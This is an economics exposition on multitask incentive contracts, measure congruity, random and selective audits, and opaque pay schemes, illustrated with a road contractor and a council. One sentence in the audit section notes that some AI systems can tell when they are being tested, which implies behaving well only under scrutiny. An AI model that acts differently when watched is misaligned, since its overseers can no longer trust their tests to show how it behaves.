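Measures can misdirect effort even when tasks don't compete for time. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version in which a risk-neutral agent takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, at a cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². Leaving out noise, the value to the principal is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, but no court can enforce a contract on y. She pays a bonus of b per unit of a measure p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ instead. The agent responds to what moves the measure, choosing a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b, and the best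 bonus is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ

We can draw f and g as arrows, where f shows how the two actions affect the value and g shows how they affect the measure. The ratio of their lengths, |f|/|g|, only adjusts for scale, as when a measure counts metres and the principal thinks in kilometres. If θ is the angle between the arrows, cos θ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At right angles, paying on the measure achieves nothing.

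For example, suppose each unit of honest paving adds 1 to the measured length and 1 to the value of the road. The contractor can also save time by tipping soil into the ditch, and each unit of tipping adds 1 to the length but subtracts 0.5 from the value. The best bonus is then (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, compared with 1 if he could not tip soil. If each unit of tipping subtracts more than 1 from the value, any positive bonus does harm.

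Economists use "congruity" for the match between what a measure rewards and what the principal wants, and "distortion" for the mismatch. George Baker's 1992 model adds the agent's private knowledge. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) uses a similar set-up, in which the agent can see before he acts how much his action will help the measure and how much it will help the principal. A contractor might know that an extra day on one stretch will improve the reading but do little for the road, while a day on the next stretch will help the road but barely change the reading. Under strong incentives, he sends the crew to the first stretch. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is a form of the multitask problem in which work under each set of conditions counts as a separate task.

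A measure is valuable if paying on it leads to useful actions. Gibbons, drawing on later work by Baker, warns against choosing a measure because it has tracked the desired result in the past. For example, dry weather reduces both road cracks and flooding, so a count of cracks may closely track flood damage even though sealing cracks does not keep fields dry. Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. This must have seemed sensible, but mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and California officials prepared to close the business across the state. Sears dropped the commissions in 1992.

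Feltham and Xie extended the analysis in 1994 to contracts with several measures. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, restates their optimal weights for a risk-neutral agent:

s = (Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d

The list d gives each task's value to the principal, each column of Y shows how one measure responds to the tasks, and s gives the pay rates. The formula is the one used in least-squares regression, and it finds the combination of measures closest to the principal's interest. Budde's congruity index is the squared cosine of the angle between that combination and the principal's interest. It equals the share of the best possible surplus that the contract can achieve.

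Let drainage be worth three times as much as the surface or the base, so that d = (1, 1, 3). Separate gauges for the surface and the base give a congruity of 2/11, or 18 percent, and ten more gauges for those two tasks would not change it. A single measure that responded to the three tasks in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, such as the total cost of repairs and of damage to neighbouring land, would have a congruity of 97 percent.

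The calculation assumes a risk-neutral agent, so it leaves out the premium that a real contractor would want for bearing the cost of storms. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* addresses the conflict between directing the agent's effort well and evaluating it precisely. A principal with enough informative measures can combine them to remove all distortion, but she should do so only if the same combination also evaluates the agent most precisely.

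Budde uses the theory to examine the balanced scorecard, a popular management system that tracks financial results alongside others such as customer satisfaction. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or the principal's benefit. A linear contract on a balanced set gets a risk-neutral agent to do exactly what the principal wants. If no measure in the set duplicates the others, she needs all of them in the contract.

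The two road gauges fail this test. The contractor can do three more units of work on the base and one less on drainage. The base reading then improves and the surface reading stays the same, but the council is no better off. The council can only run the test on tasks it knows about, however. If it lists only the surface and the base, then d = (1, 1) and the two gauges appear to score 100 percent.

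Setting the weights is fairly easy once every task has a signal. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) studies agents whose cost rises by a factor of 2ᵏ when they double their effort on every task. If the principal's benefit is a weighted sum of the efforts and she pays no fixed sum, the best rate for each task is its value divided by k. With k = 2, a unit of drainage worth $30,000 should earn the contractor $15,000, and a unit of surface worth $10,000 should earn $5,000. The council needs an unbiased signal for each task but doesn't need to know which one he finds harder.

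### Weaker incentives and tighter rules

A principal who can't measure a task can still make it more attractive by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains much of the difference between employees and independent contractors. Someone who owns the equipment or the business benefits from keeping it in good condition, so he can be paid a large commission on sales without running it down. An employee on the same commission would neglect it, so the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

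Fast-food chains were their example. Around 1990, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profits. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar. The pattern fits the theory, though other differences between owners and managers may also help explain it.

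Ownership helps only with effects that reach the owner. If the council let the contractor run the road for twenty years and collect tolls, he would have good reason to build a thick base. He would care about flooded fields only if the water also damaged the road.

Another way to protect unmeasured work is to forbid some alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an employer who can ban a private activity but can't limit the time spent on it. For example, a rule against all personal phone calls is easier to enforce than one that allows them for 2 percent of the working day. Suppose each hour of the crew's work on the road is worth $100 to the council. The contractor can also send the crew to pave farm driveways, which earns him $160 times the square root of the hours they spend there. He moves the crew back when another hour on driveways would earn him less than another hour on the road.

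If the council pays him $80 an hour for measured work, he spends one hour on driveways and earns $160 from it. The council loses $100 worth of work, so it makes sense to allow driveway work and split the gain through the fixed part of his pay. If measurement is poor and the council pays only $40 an hour, he spends four hours on driveways and earns $320. The council then loses $400 worth of work, so it should ban driveway work, as it should at any rate below $50.

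Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that people with strong performance pay should have more freedom, and that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. In their model, an employer should choose which activities to ban based on how easily they attract too much of the agent's time, so the banned activities need not be the least useful ones.

The council can ban driveways only if someone has thought of them. It could instead list what the contractor may do, for example by requiring written approval for any earthworks outside the approved plan. Such a rule would cover the earth bank described earlier, which nobody at the council had imagined. It would also delay harmless work, and someone would still have to notice when the contractor broke the rule.

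### Dividing the work between people

The council could also give the drainage to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical agents and many small tasks. They find that only one agent should be responsible for each task, because paying two people on the same noisy signal exposes both to its risk. One agent should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives and a heavier workload, while the other should get the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives and a lighter workload.

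In the three-task example, the council might give eight crew-weeks to a contractor paid on the surface and the base, and hire a drainage crew for four weeks at a flat wage. If the drainage crew puts in its four weeks, the total is 4.16, the same as with all three measures, and nobody has to measure drainage.

Dividing the work this way removes the contractor's reason to neglect the ditches, but he still has a reason to tip soil into them, and now someone else has to dig it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can separate tasks. For example, the same work produces both quantity and quality, so a worker paid for quantity can always sacrifice quality.

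Chaigneau and Sahuguet study jobs that a principal can't split, such as deciding how to divide a company's budget. The manager in their model has a preferred division and dislikes departing from it. They show that if one dimension of the job is much harder to measure than the other, the principal does best to hire a manager who cares more than she does about the poorly measured dimension. She can then pay strongly for performance on the well-measured dimension and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the other. She should also pay less for performance on the poorly measured dimension than she would if the manager shared her preferences.

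In the road example, this means finding a contractor who gives drainage a weight of 1 without being paid for it. If the surface and the base are measured, he would spend four weeks on each task. A contractor who farms land below the road might qualify.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that this explains why some companies that profess environmental and social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals, yet tie very little of their pay to them. Other researchers call the weak incentives window dressing. Both explanations predict weak incentives, so it would help to know whom the companies hired. Hiring executives for their concerns also has a practical weakness, because candidates for a well-paid job have every reason to profess the right ones.

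### Terms left open on purpose

Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when a court can't verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other aspects that it could verify unspecified in the contract.

Suppose the council can see whether the ditches are in good order, but no court could decide whether the contractor had maintained them properly. Maintaining them costs him $20,000. The council also has repair work to give out next year, which would bring him a profit of $60,000. If the contract promises him the repairs, he can neglect the ditches, save the $20,000 and still get the work. If the contract doesn't promise him the repairs, the council can make that work depend on the condition of the ditches, which gives him a reason to maintain them. This works as long as he expects the council to award the repairs fairly, and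 not, for instance, to always give them to a relative of the mayor.

Better formal measures can undermine informal rewards of this kind. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), study firms that combine formal pay with bonuses based on a manager's judgement. No court will enforce such a bonus, so the employee must believe that the firm values the relationship too much to break its word. When objective measures are close to perfect, the firm can manage well enough with formal pay alone, so it loses little by refusing to pay the bonus. The employee therefore has no reason to trust the promise.

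Suppose the council has promised an informal bonus of $30,000 for well-kept ditches, and the arrangement is worth $20,000 a year more to it than a contract based on gauges alone. At an interest rate of 10 percent, breaking the promise would cost the council $200,000 in present value, so the council pays the bonus. If a better gauge for the base cuts the yearly advantage to $2,000, breaking the promise costs only $20,000. The council would then gain by keeping the $30,000, and a contractor who can work this out will stop clearing the ditches.

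But Baker and colleagues show that more accurate objective measures sometimes make the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose by breaking its promises. In those cases, the best contract puts more weight on the manager's judgement than before.

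## Random audits: how often to check and what checking cannot deter

The council could find out which contractors had built the base properly by digging up every road, but this would be expensive. It could instead dig up a few roads chosen at random. If contractors don't know which roads will be chosen and would lose enough if caught doing bad work, a few audits may keep all of them honest.

### The deterrence condition

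Suppose a contractor saves an amount g by laying the base too thin. The council audits each job with probability p, and an audit detects a thin base with probability d. If the council catches him, he loses F, which includes any savings he has to hand back. A contractor who cares only about his average income will do the job properly if

p·d·F ≥ g

Let g be $10,000, d be 0.8 and F be $100,000. An audit probability of 0.125, or one job in eight, is then enough. If an audit costs $20,000, the council spends $2,500 per job on average, compared with $20,000 if it audits every job. (Choosing which jobs to audit by their results, for instance only those with good results, can save more.)

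Only the product of p and d matters to the contractor, so the council could do fewer audits and make each one more thorough. Rablen (2014), in *Audit probability versus effectiveness*, studies a tax authority that faces this choice with a fixed fine. He finds that an authority trying to maximise revenue doesn't choose the mix that produces the most voluntary compliance.

Larger penalties allow rarer audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover from the sale. Even if all the turnover were profit, auditing 10 to 20 percent of exports would be enough to deter them, provided the audits caught every violation. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, checking one trip in 21 would deter drivers from evading a $5 toll.

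If the contractor can save $90,000 by cheating, no audit rate deters him, because he expects to lose only $80,000 even if the council audits every job. The council needs better audits or something more for him to lose, such as future work. In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) finds that the threat of firing an agent later complements verification and reduces its cost over time. If the contractor would also lose $60,000 of profit from later contracts, his loss if caught, F, rises to $160,000, and auditing just over 70 percent of jobs is enough to deter him.

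If d is zero, neither more audits nor larger penalties help. This is the case for an unforeseen effect such as flooding, which nobody has told the auditor to look for. The auditor might notice a flooded field by luck, but a small chance of this may not deter the contractor. If g is $10,000, F is $100,000 and the chance of noticing is 5 percent, the expected penalty is $5,000, half of g, even if the council audits every job.

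The condition also assumes that the contractor can't tell beforehand which jobs the council will audit. If he can, he can behave well on those jobs alone. Some AI systems can similarly tell when they are being tested.

### From fixed rules to random audits

Much of the theory of auditing concerns checks on what people report, such as their income, rather than on what they did. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who want to share a risk, such as a business owner and an outside investor. Only the owner knows what the business earned, unless somebody pays to verify it. The two agree in advance which incomes require verification and how much the owner will pay in each case.

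Townsend first assumes that each income level is either always verified or never verified. The owner must then pay the same amount for every unverified income, or he would always report the one with the lowest payment. He must also pay less when his income is verified, or he would never ask for verification. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best contract requires verification only for low incomes. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the borrower either repays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and faces an investigation. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

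Townsend then shows that random verification can do better than his fixed rule, and he calls this a major criticism of that rule. Suppose a business earns $100,000 in a good year and $20,000 in a bad one. It owes the lender $60,000 after a good year and all $20,000 after a bad one. An honest owner keeps $40,000 in a good year. An owner who falsely reports a bad year keeps $80,000 if the lender doesn't check and nothing if the lender does. If the lender checks half of all reported bad years, a lying owner keeps $40,000 on average, the same as an honest one, so the lender can skip the other half. The lender can check a risk-averse owner even less often. If the owner's utility falls without limit as his income approaches zero, almost any chance of a check will keep him honest.

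*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) derives efficient schemes for collecting money from a risk-neutral agent whose wealth is unknown. Under these schemes, richer agents pay more before any audit, the audit probability falls as wealth rises, and agents can get a rebate after an audit.

The rebates reduce the number of audits the lender needs. Suppose the business can also have a middling year, when it earns $60,000 and the lender wants $45,000 on average. An owner who earned $100,000 might claim to have had a middling year. If everyone who makes that claim pays $45,000 unless an audit exposes a lie, the lender has to audit 27 percent of these claims to deter him. If the lender instead collects about $53,000 from those it doesn't audit and returns everything to those it audits and finds honest, it has to audit only 15 percent. An honest owner still pays $45,000 on average, but a liar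 pays $60,000 on average because he gets no rebate. With rebates, the lender would audit 62.5 percent of bad-year reports and no good-year reports.

A rebate tempts an agent to lie only if it is paid without an audit, because an audit would expose him. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, therefore conclude that the principal should make the rebate after an audit as large as possible before returning anything to agents she hasn't audited.

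They also find that a fixed rule is efficient only when the agent hands over everything he has up to some amount and nothing beyond it, as in Townsend's loan. Random audits work only on people who have something to lose. Under this loan, someone who owes $60,000 and earned $59,000 has to hand over all of it. If he reports honestly, he keeps nothing, so an audit can't leave him worse off, and he will lie unless an audit is certain.

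How much can randomness save? Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, who studied random audits of risk-averse agents in 1989, suggested that with risk-neutral agents the cost could come arbitrarily close to zero. Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, proves that it can't if the agent has limited liability. An owner can always report a low income x. If the lender audits that report with probability p, he pays at most p times his true income plus x on average. The lender has to recover its loan K, and average income is X̄, so p·X̄ + x must be at least K. This gives

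p ≥ (K − x)/X̄

Large rewards for honesty don't get around this bound, because the owner can still claim the lowest income.

For example, suppose a project costs $80,000 and is equally likely to earn any amount from zero to $200,000. An audit costs $20,000. With a fixed rule, the lender has to ask for $160,000 and audit whenever the owner can't pay it, which is 80 percent of the time. Audits then cost $16,000 on average, out of an average profit of $20,000 before audit costs. Snyder's bound means that random audits must cost at least $3,200, and he notes that the true minimum is higher in cases like this one. A report of zero income still requires an audit at least 80 percent of the time.

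### Paying more on audited jobs

Audits can bring rewards as well as punishments. Suppose the council wants to pay $10,000 for each centimetre of base but can't afford to measure every road. It could measure one road in eight and pay $80,000 per centimetre on those roads. A contractor who cares only about his average income still expects $10,000 for each centimetre he lays, so he acts as he would if the council measured every road.

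The same method works for any audit probability p if the council multiplies the usual pay rate for thickness by 1/p on audited jobs and pays nothing for thickness on the rest. A risk-neutral agent with no ceiling on his pay then has the same incentives as under full measurement, including the bad ones. If measuring the base on every job would lead him to neglect the ditches, measuring it on a random one in eight jobs at eight times the rate will too.

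In principle, the council could make audits as rare as it liked. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) describe such a scheme in *Contracts with Inspections* but set it aside as trivial and not very useful in practice, because the agent would have to accept a payment that almost never comes.

Risk aversion quickly becomes a problem. Suppose that proper work on the base costs the contractor $30,000 and that his risk aversion is 0.00001 per dollar, as before, at every level of wealth. A one-in-eight chance of $240,000 is worth only about $12,100 to him. No prize on one job in eight, however large, is worth more to him than a certain $13,400, so the council can't get him to do the work this way. If it audits half of all jobs, a prize of about $73,000 is enough. His average pay is then $36,500, which is $6,500 more than his costs, but the council saves $10,000 on audits. (A contractor with dozens of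 small jobs would mind the risk less, because the prizes would average out.)

Fines work the other way. With the same risk aversion, the contractor from the first example, who saves $10,000 by cheating and could lose $100,000, can be deterred by auditing only one job in thirteen instead of one in eight. An honest contractor bears no risk unless he can be wrongly found to have cheated, in which case he will want extra pay for that risk.

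Any cap on pay also limits how rare audits can be. Suppose the council can add at most 5 percent to the contract price, the most common maximum among the highway agencies in Hanna's survey. To match the incentive of a 2 percent bonus on every job, it would have to audit at least 40 percent of jobs.

Penalties can follow the same rule. In *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, Polinsky considers offenders who pretend to be poor to escape a fine. He finds that the best fine for misreporting wealth equals the fine for the original offence divided by the audit probability. If the original fine is $10,000 and the authority audits a quarter of those who claim to be poor, the fine for lying should be $40,000.

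Ezra and colleagues focus on contracts where the principal promises a payment for success, and her only penalty for catching the agent doing something other than the agreed work is to withhold that payment. In an example adapted from theirs, a sound road is worth $100,000 to the council. Proper work costs the contractor $35,000 and always produces a sound road, while a cheap job costs him $10,000 and produces a sound road half the time. Without inspections, the council has to pay $50,000 for a sound road to get proper work, and it keeps $50,000. If it inspects every job for $10,000, it can pay $35,000 and keep $55,000. If it inspects three jobs in seven, it can still pay $35,000, because a contractor who does the cheap job breaks even on average, as he does with proper work, and the council keeps about $60,700.

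### When the auditor would rather not audit

Suppose the council announces that it will audit slightly more than one job in eight, and every contractor responds by laying a proper base. Each audit then costs $20,000 and finds nothing. Once the roads are finished, the council would save money by cancelling the audits, and contractors who expect this will go back to laying thin bases. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that it is also very hard to check whether a principal is following a random audit policy. A council that audits nobody this month may have broken its promise, or its random draw may have selected no jobs.

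If the council can't commit to a policy, both sides may end up acting at random. Suppose the council's only gain from an audit is the penalty it recovers, and let v be the share of jobs with a thin base. An audit recovers v × 0.8 × $100,000 on average and costs $20,000. The council is willing to audit some jobs and skip others only if the average recovery equals the cost, which makes v one quarter. Contractors are willing to cheat on some jobs and not others only if the council audits one in eight. The audit rate is about the same as in the original plan, but a quarter of the roads have thin bases.

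If each thin base causes $100,000 of damage, the council loses $25,000 per job on average, and the penalties it collects cover only the cost of the audits. If the council could make a promise that contractors believed, it would spend a little over $2,500 per job and have no thin bases.

A larger gain from cheating would raise the audit rate but leave the share of roads with thin bases at one quarter. Cheaper audits or larger penalties would reduce that share, and so would giving the council other reasons to find thin bases. For instance, if catching a violation also let the council prevent the $100,000 of damage, the share would fall to one eighth.

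*Truth-telling and the Role of Limited Liability in Costly State Verification Loan Contracts* examines loans where the lender can't commit to audits. It finds that borrowers may lie at random, or they may tell the truth while the lender audits at random. *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2024) finds that when a principal can commit to either her inspections or her later actions, but not both, the equilibrium she prefers has no random inspection.

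The council could make its promise more believable by paying for audits in advance. If it hires an inspector for the year, it saves nothing by leaving him idle. Yim (2009) studies this kind of budget commitment in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) suggest that a principal who deals with many agents can commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them each period. Contractors can check that commitment by counting inspections, even if they can't verify that the draw was random.

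*Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) shows that a government can put a manager in charge of tax audits, pay him according to publicly observable totals, and do as well as if it had committed to an audit policy. It does less well if it keeps control of the audits and commits directly to the same totals. A manager whose pay depends on such totals may have good reason to keep auditing even when audits no longer pay for themselves.

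Pollrich's solution uses a mediator. Suppose a contractor knows whether the ground is soft and cheap to dig or rocky and expensive, and the council wants to know before it agrees on a price. If he tells the council directly and it believes him, it has no reason to audit, so he can safely say the ground is rocky even when it is soft. Instead, he reports to a mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The council sees the contract but not the report, and decides after the work whether to audit his costs.

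For example, the mediator might sometimes give a contractor with soft ground the contract meant for rocky ground. The council then knows that some contractors on that contract have low costs, which can make an audit worthwhile. Pollrich finds that letting the contractor choose from a menu of contracts generally works less well. He suggests that negotiated rulemaking, where a regulator and the affected parties draft rules together, could fill the mediator's role. But the council has to trust the mediator to assign contracts at random with the agreed odds, and it may still overpay some contractors with soft ground.

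### Limited audit capacity

A council may not be able to add inspectors at short notice. Suppose it can audit one job a month, and each contractor can save $10,000 by laying a thin base. With eight jobs, each contractor faces a one-in-eight chance of an audit, which is just enough to deter cheating. With nine jobs, the expected loss from cheating falls to about $8,900, so all nine contractors cheat. The council would do better to announce that it will audit one of eight named jobs and leave the ninth alone, because then only one contractor cheats. Varas and colleagues cite a related result by Edward Lazear, who found that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

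Audit capacity also has to cover different kinds of cheating. Suppose contractors can claim an extra $20,000 for hitting rock or $12,000 for pumping out groundwater, and must pay $100,000 if an audit exposes a false claim. If the council audits 20 percent of rock claims and no groundwater claims, a dishonest contractor will claim groundwater. In the model by Das and colleagues, agents who lie choose whichever lie pays best after audits, so setting audit rates efficiently requires comparing the value of different lies. Auditing 16 percent of rock claims and 8 percent of groundwater claims makes each lie worth $4,000 on average. Auditing more rock claims alone would then shift the lying to groundwater. To stop both lies, the council would have to audit 20 percent of rock claims and 12 percent of groundwater claims.

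Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides resources among agents who all want as much as possible, such as a regulator that gives out carbon permits and can check only some firms' needs. Each firm can take a basic allowance without an audit. Firms that ask for more enter an audit pool, where the regulator is more likely to audit larger requests. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if it was honest and nothing if it lied. Even an honest firm may get less than it asked for if it isn't audited.

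In the worked example, there are two firms and one audit, and each firm's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 permits. The basic allowance is about 16. A firm that needs 43 is audited about half the time, and gets 43 permits if it is audited and 32 if not. A firm that falsely claimed to need 43 would get nothing if audited and 32 if not, for an average of about 16, which is no better than the basic allowance. The random audits and reduced allowances together remove the gain from lying, but they hurt honest firms that aren't audited.

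As the numbers of firms and audits grow in proportion, total demand for audits becomes predictable. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that a fixed audit capacity then has the same effect as a constant price per audit, which most earlier theory assumes.

A principal can also save audit capacity by not checking people who have nothing to lose. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) notes that a principal with a limited number of objects to give out doesn't need to audit anyone who won't receive one, since she couldn't penalise him for lying. Likewise, the council has no reason to check the claims of a bidder who didn't win the contract.

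### Random timing or regular reviews

Some work, such as keeping ditches clear, continues for years. If the council inspects on May 1 every year, the contractor can neglect the ditches all winter and clear them in April. Random inspections avoid this problem, but they may happen when the council has little to learn.

Varas and colleagues model this choice for a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. Inspections reveal the firm's current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. Today's effort is worth less to the firm if the next inspection is far away, because quality may change before then and because the firm prefers earlier profits. Let T be the time until the next inspection. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment, the average value of

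e^(−(r+λ)T)

is at least some threshold q. Here r is the firm's discount rate, λ measures how fast quality changes, and q is higher when effort costs more.

Suppose r + λ is 0.5 per year and q is 0.5. With regular inspections, incentives are weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To maintain full effort even then, the principal has to inspect about every 1.4 years, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs the rest of the time. If inspections come at random with the same chance at every moment, the incentive is constant. An average gap of two years is then enough, so the principal inspects about 30 percent less often.

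Regular reviews have an advantage when the principal values the information itself, for example to help parents choose a school. Another inspection soon after the last would tell her little, because she already has a good idea of the firm's quality. Varas and colleagues find that fully random timing is best when incentives are the only concern, and that regular reviews tend to be best when firms need little encouragement and information is valuable. They mention that restaurant hygiene inspections in the United States are random, while aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

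When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, a firm isn't inspected again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the principal inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a chance of inspection that doesn't depend on how long a firm has been waiting. The length of the period can depend on whether the last inspection found good or bad quality.

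## Keeping the agent unsure which task will be checked

Random audits can hold a contractor to one standard, such as the thickness of the base. The council also wants to stop him from neglecting one task for another, and it can't afford to measure every task on every road. It could use a cheap measurement to decide when to make an expensive one, or choose at random which task counts.

### Auditing the ditches after a good surface

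When a task is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999) shows in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* that selective audits can make strong incentives workable again. The principal always measures the visible task and audits the less tangible one only when the visible result is good.

Suppose careful paving raises the chance of a smooth surface from 0.4 to 0.8, and clearing the ditches raises the chance that an auditor finds them in order from 0.2 to 0.9. Either job alone costs the contractor $15,000, and both together cost $32,000 because they compete for the same crew. The council sends an auditor to the ditches only if the surface is smooth. It then pays $50,000 if the ditches are in order and deducts $10,000 if they aren't.

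An audit is worth $44,000 on average to a contractor who has cleared the ditches and $2,000 to one who hasn't. Careful paving makes an audit more likely, which earns him $17,600 if the ditches are clear but only $800 if they are blocked. Clearing the ditches earns him $33,600 if he paves carefully and $16,800 if he doesn't. Doing either job therefore raises the return on the other by $16,800, far more than the extra $2,000 it costs to do both, so he does both. Economists call the two jobs complements. Adding a bonus for smooth surfaces would now give him more reason to clear the ditches, whereas it would normally pull the crew away from them.

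The same scheme can work when the tasks belong to different principals, such as a council that wants a road and a drainage board that wants clear ditches. Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, shows that under this scheme each principal's incentives help the other, although competing principals normally weaken each other's incentives. The principals must agree beforehand whose task gets the occasional audit, and the drainage board must be able to see the road surface results.

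### Who wants to be audited?

The scheme depends on the contractor wanting the audit, and a risk-averse contractor may not. In Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel (1996), in *Environmental Auditing in Management Systems and Public Policy*, a company always sees a manager's financial results and sometimes audits his care for the environment. With an audit, the optimal-pay condition gains a term for the audited task:

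1/U′(w) = λ + μ₁·f_a/f + μ₂·h_b/h

Here a and b are the efforts on the visible and the audited task, and f and h are the probabilities of the measured results on those tasks. The last term is positive after a good audit, negative after a bad one and zero on average, so pay varies more after an audit than without one.

Whether the agent likes this gamble depends on how his risk aversion changes with his income. Suppose he earns $64,000 without an audit. Good and bad audits are equally likely, and they raise or lower the right-hand side by a quarter. The table shows his pay for four levels of relative risk aversion, which is risk aversion multiplied by income.

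| Relative risk aversion | Pay after a good audit | Pay after a bad audit | Average | Sure pay he values as much as an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $125,000 | $27,000 | $76,000 | $70,100 |
| 1/2 | $100,000 | $36,000 | $68,000 | $64,000 |
| 1 | $80,000 | $48,000 | $64,000 | $62,000 |
| 2 | $71,600 | $55,400 | $63,500 | $62,500 |

Only the agent in the top row prefers to be audited. Sinclair-Desgagné's general condition for this preference is that the agent's absolute prudence, −U‴/U″, must exceed three times his absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′. Absolute prudence measures how strongly risk makes a person take precautions such as saving. When prudence is between two and three times risk aversion, an audit raises the agent's average pay, but not by enough to make up for the risk.

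If relative risk aversion is the same at every income, the condition requires it to be below one half. A person with relative risk aversion of exactly one half and no other money would value a coin toss between nothing and $100,000 at $25,000, and the condition fails for anyone more cautious. It also fails for the road contractor in the earlier examples, even if his risk aversion is very small. His absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, so his prudence equals his risk aversion.

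For such a contractor, the council should audit after bad surfaces instead. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, compare the two policies when both lead to the same number of audits. The evidence about effort has the same mean and variance under both, so the choice depends on whether the agent can better bear the added risk when his pay is high or when it is low. In *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* (2007), they describe this as balancing incentives against downside risk.

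Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel find that audits after bad results still raise effort on both tasks compared with no audits, because the agent works on the visible task to avoid an audit and on the other in case one comes. But better paving then makes it less likely that anyone will check the ditches, which weakens the reason to clear them. Gabel and Sinclair-Desgagné (1994), in *Environmental Audits and Incentive Compensation*, add that if the company announced an audit, an agent who expected to lose from it might quit just beforehand.

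Sinclair-Desgagné's result also requires that effort on each task affect only that task's measure. A contractor who tips soil into the ditch to leave more time for paving breaks this condition, because a good surface is then some evidence of a blocked ditch. Auditing after good surfaces might still be sensible as a way to catch him, but this reason is different from Sinclair-Desgagné's. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné note that when the two measures are correlated, it can be best to audit after both very good and very bad results.

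### Opaque pay for two tasks

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know which part of a subject the examiners will test must study all of it. Bevan and Hood made a similar case for keeping English hospitals unsure how the government would assess them. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer work out when the benefits of this kind of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

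Their agent has two tasks, and one is m times as costly to him as the other, with m at least 1. Only he knows which. If task 1 is the cheaper, efforts e₁ and e₂ cost him ½(e₁ + m·e₂)². The principal sees a noisy measure of each effort, and her benefit is

(δ·smaller effort + larger effort)/(δ + 1)

With δ = 2, for example, the task that gets less effort counts double. Balanced effort is efficient if δ is greater than m.

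If the principal pays the same known rate for both tasks, the agent puts all his effort into the easier one, even if it is only 1 percent easier. If the other task is m times as hard for him, she would have to pay m times as much for it to get him to work on both. But an agent who finds that task easier would like the contract even more, and would do only the higher-paid task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

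Under their opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns the rate β, and the other earns kβ, with k between −1 and 1. The agent knows β and k but has to choose his efforts before he learns the result of the toss. If he works on both tasks, his efforts satisfy

larger effort + m·smaller effort = β(1 + k)/(m + 1)

larger effort − smaller effort = ln[(m − k)/(1 − km)] / (r·β·(1 − k))

where r is his risk aversion. The gap shrinks as r grows, and it is easiest to see why when k = 0, so that only one task pays. An agent who has done more of the cheap task earns well if the coin picks it and badly if it doesn't. An extra dollar is worth more to him in the bad case, so work on the costlier task serves as insurance. He adds to it until a dollar in the bad case is worth exactly m times a dollar in the good case, which makes up for the extra cost.

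When m is 1.1 and β is 1, an agent with r = 4 puts 0.24 units of effort into the easier task and 0.22 into the other. If r is 1, he puts in 0.28 and 0.18. If r is 0.2 or less, he does only the easier task, and the coin toss achieves nothing.

The agent wants compensation for two risks. The first comes from the toss itself and costs the principal only 0.0003 in this example when r is 4. The second comes from basing pay on a single noisy measure, and it costs more. If the measurement errors are independent with a variance of 0.02, the premium for this second risk is 0.04, about twice what it would be if both tasks counted equally. Raising k spreads pay over both measures and reduces this premium, but it also weakens the agent's reason to balance his effort.

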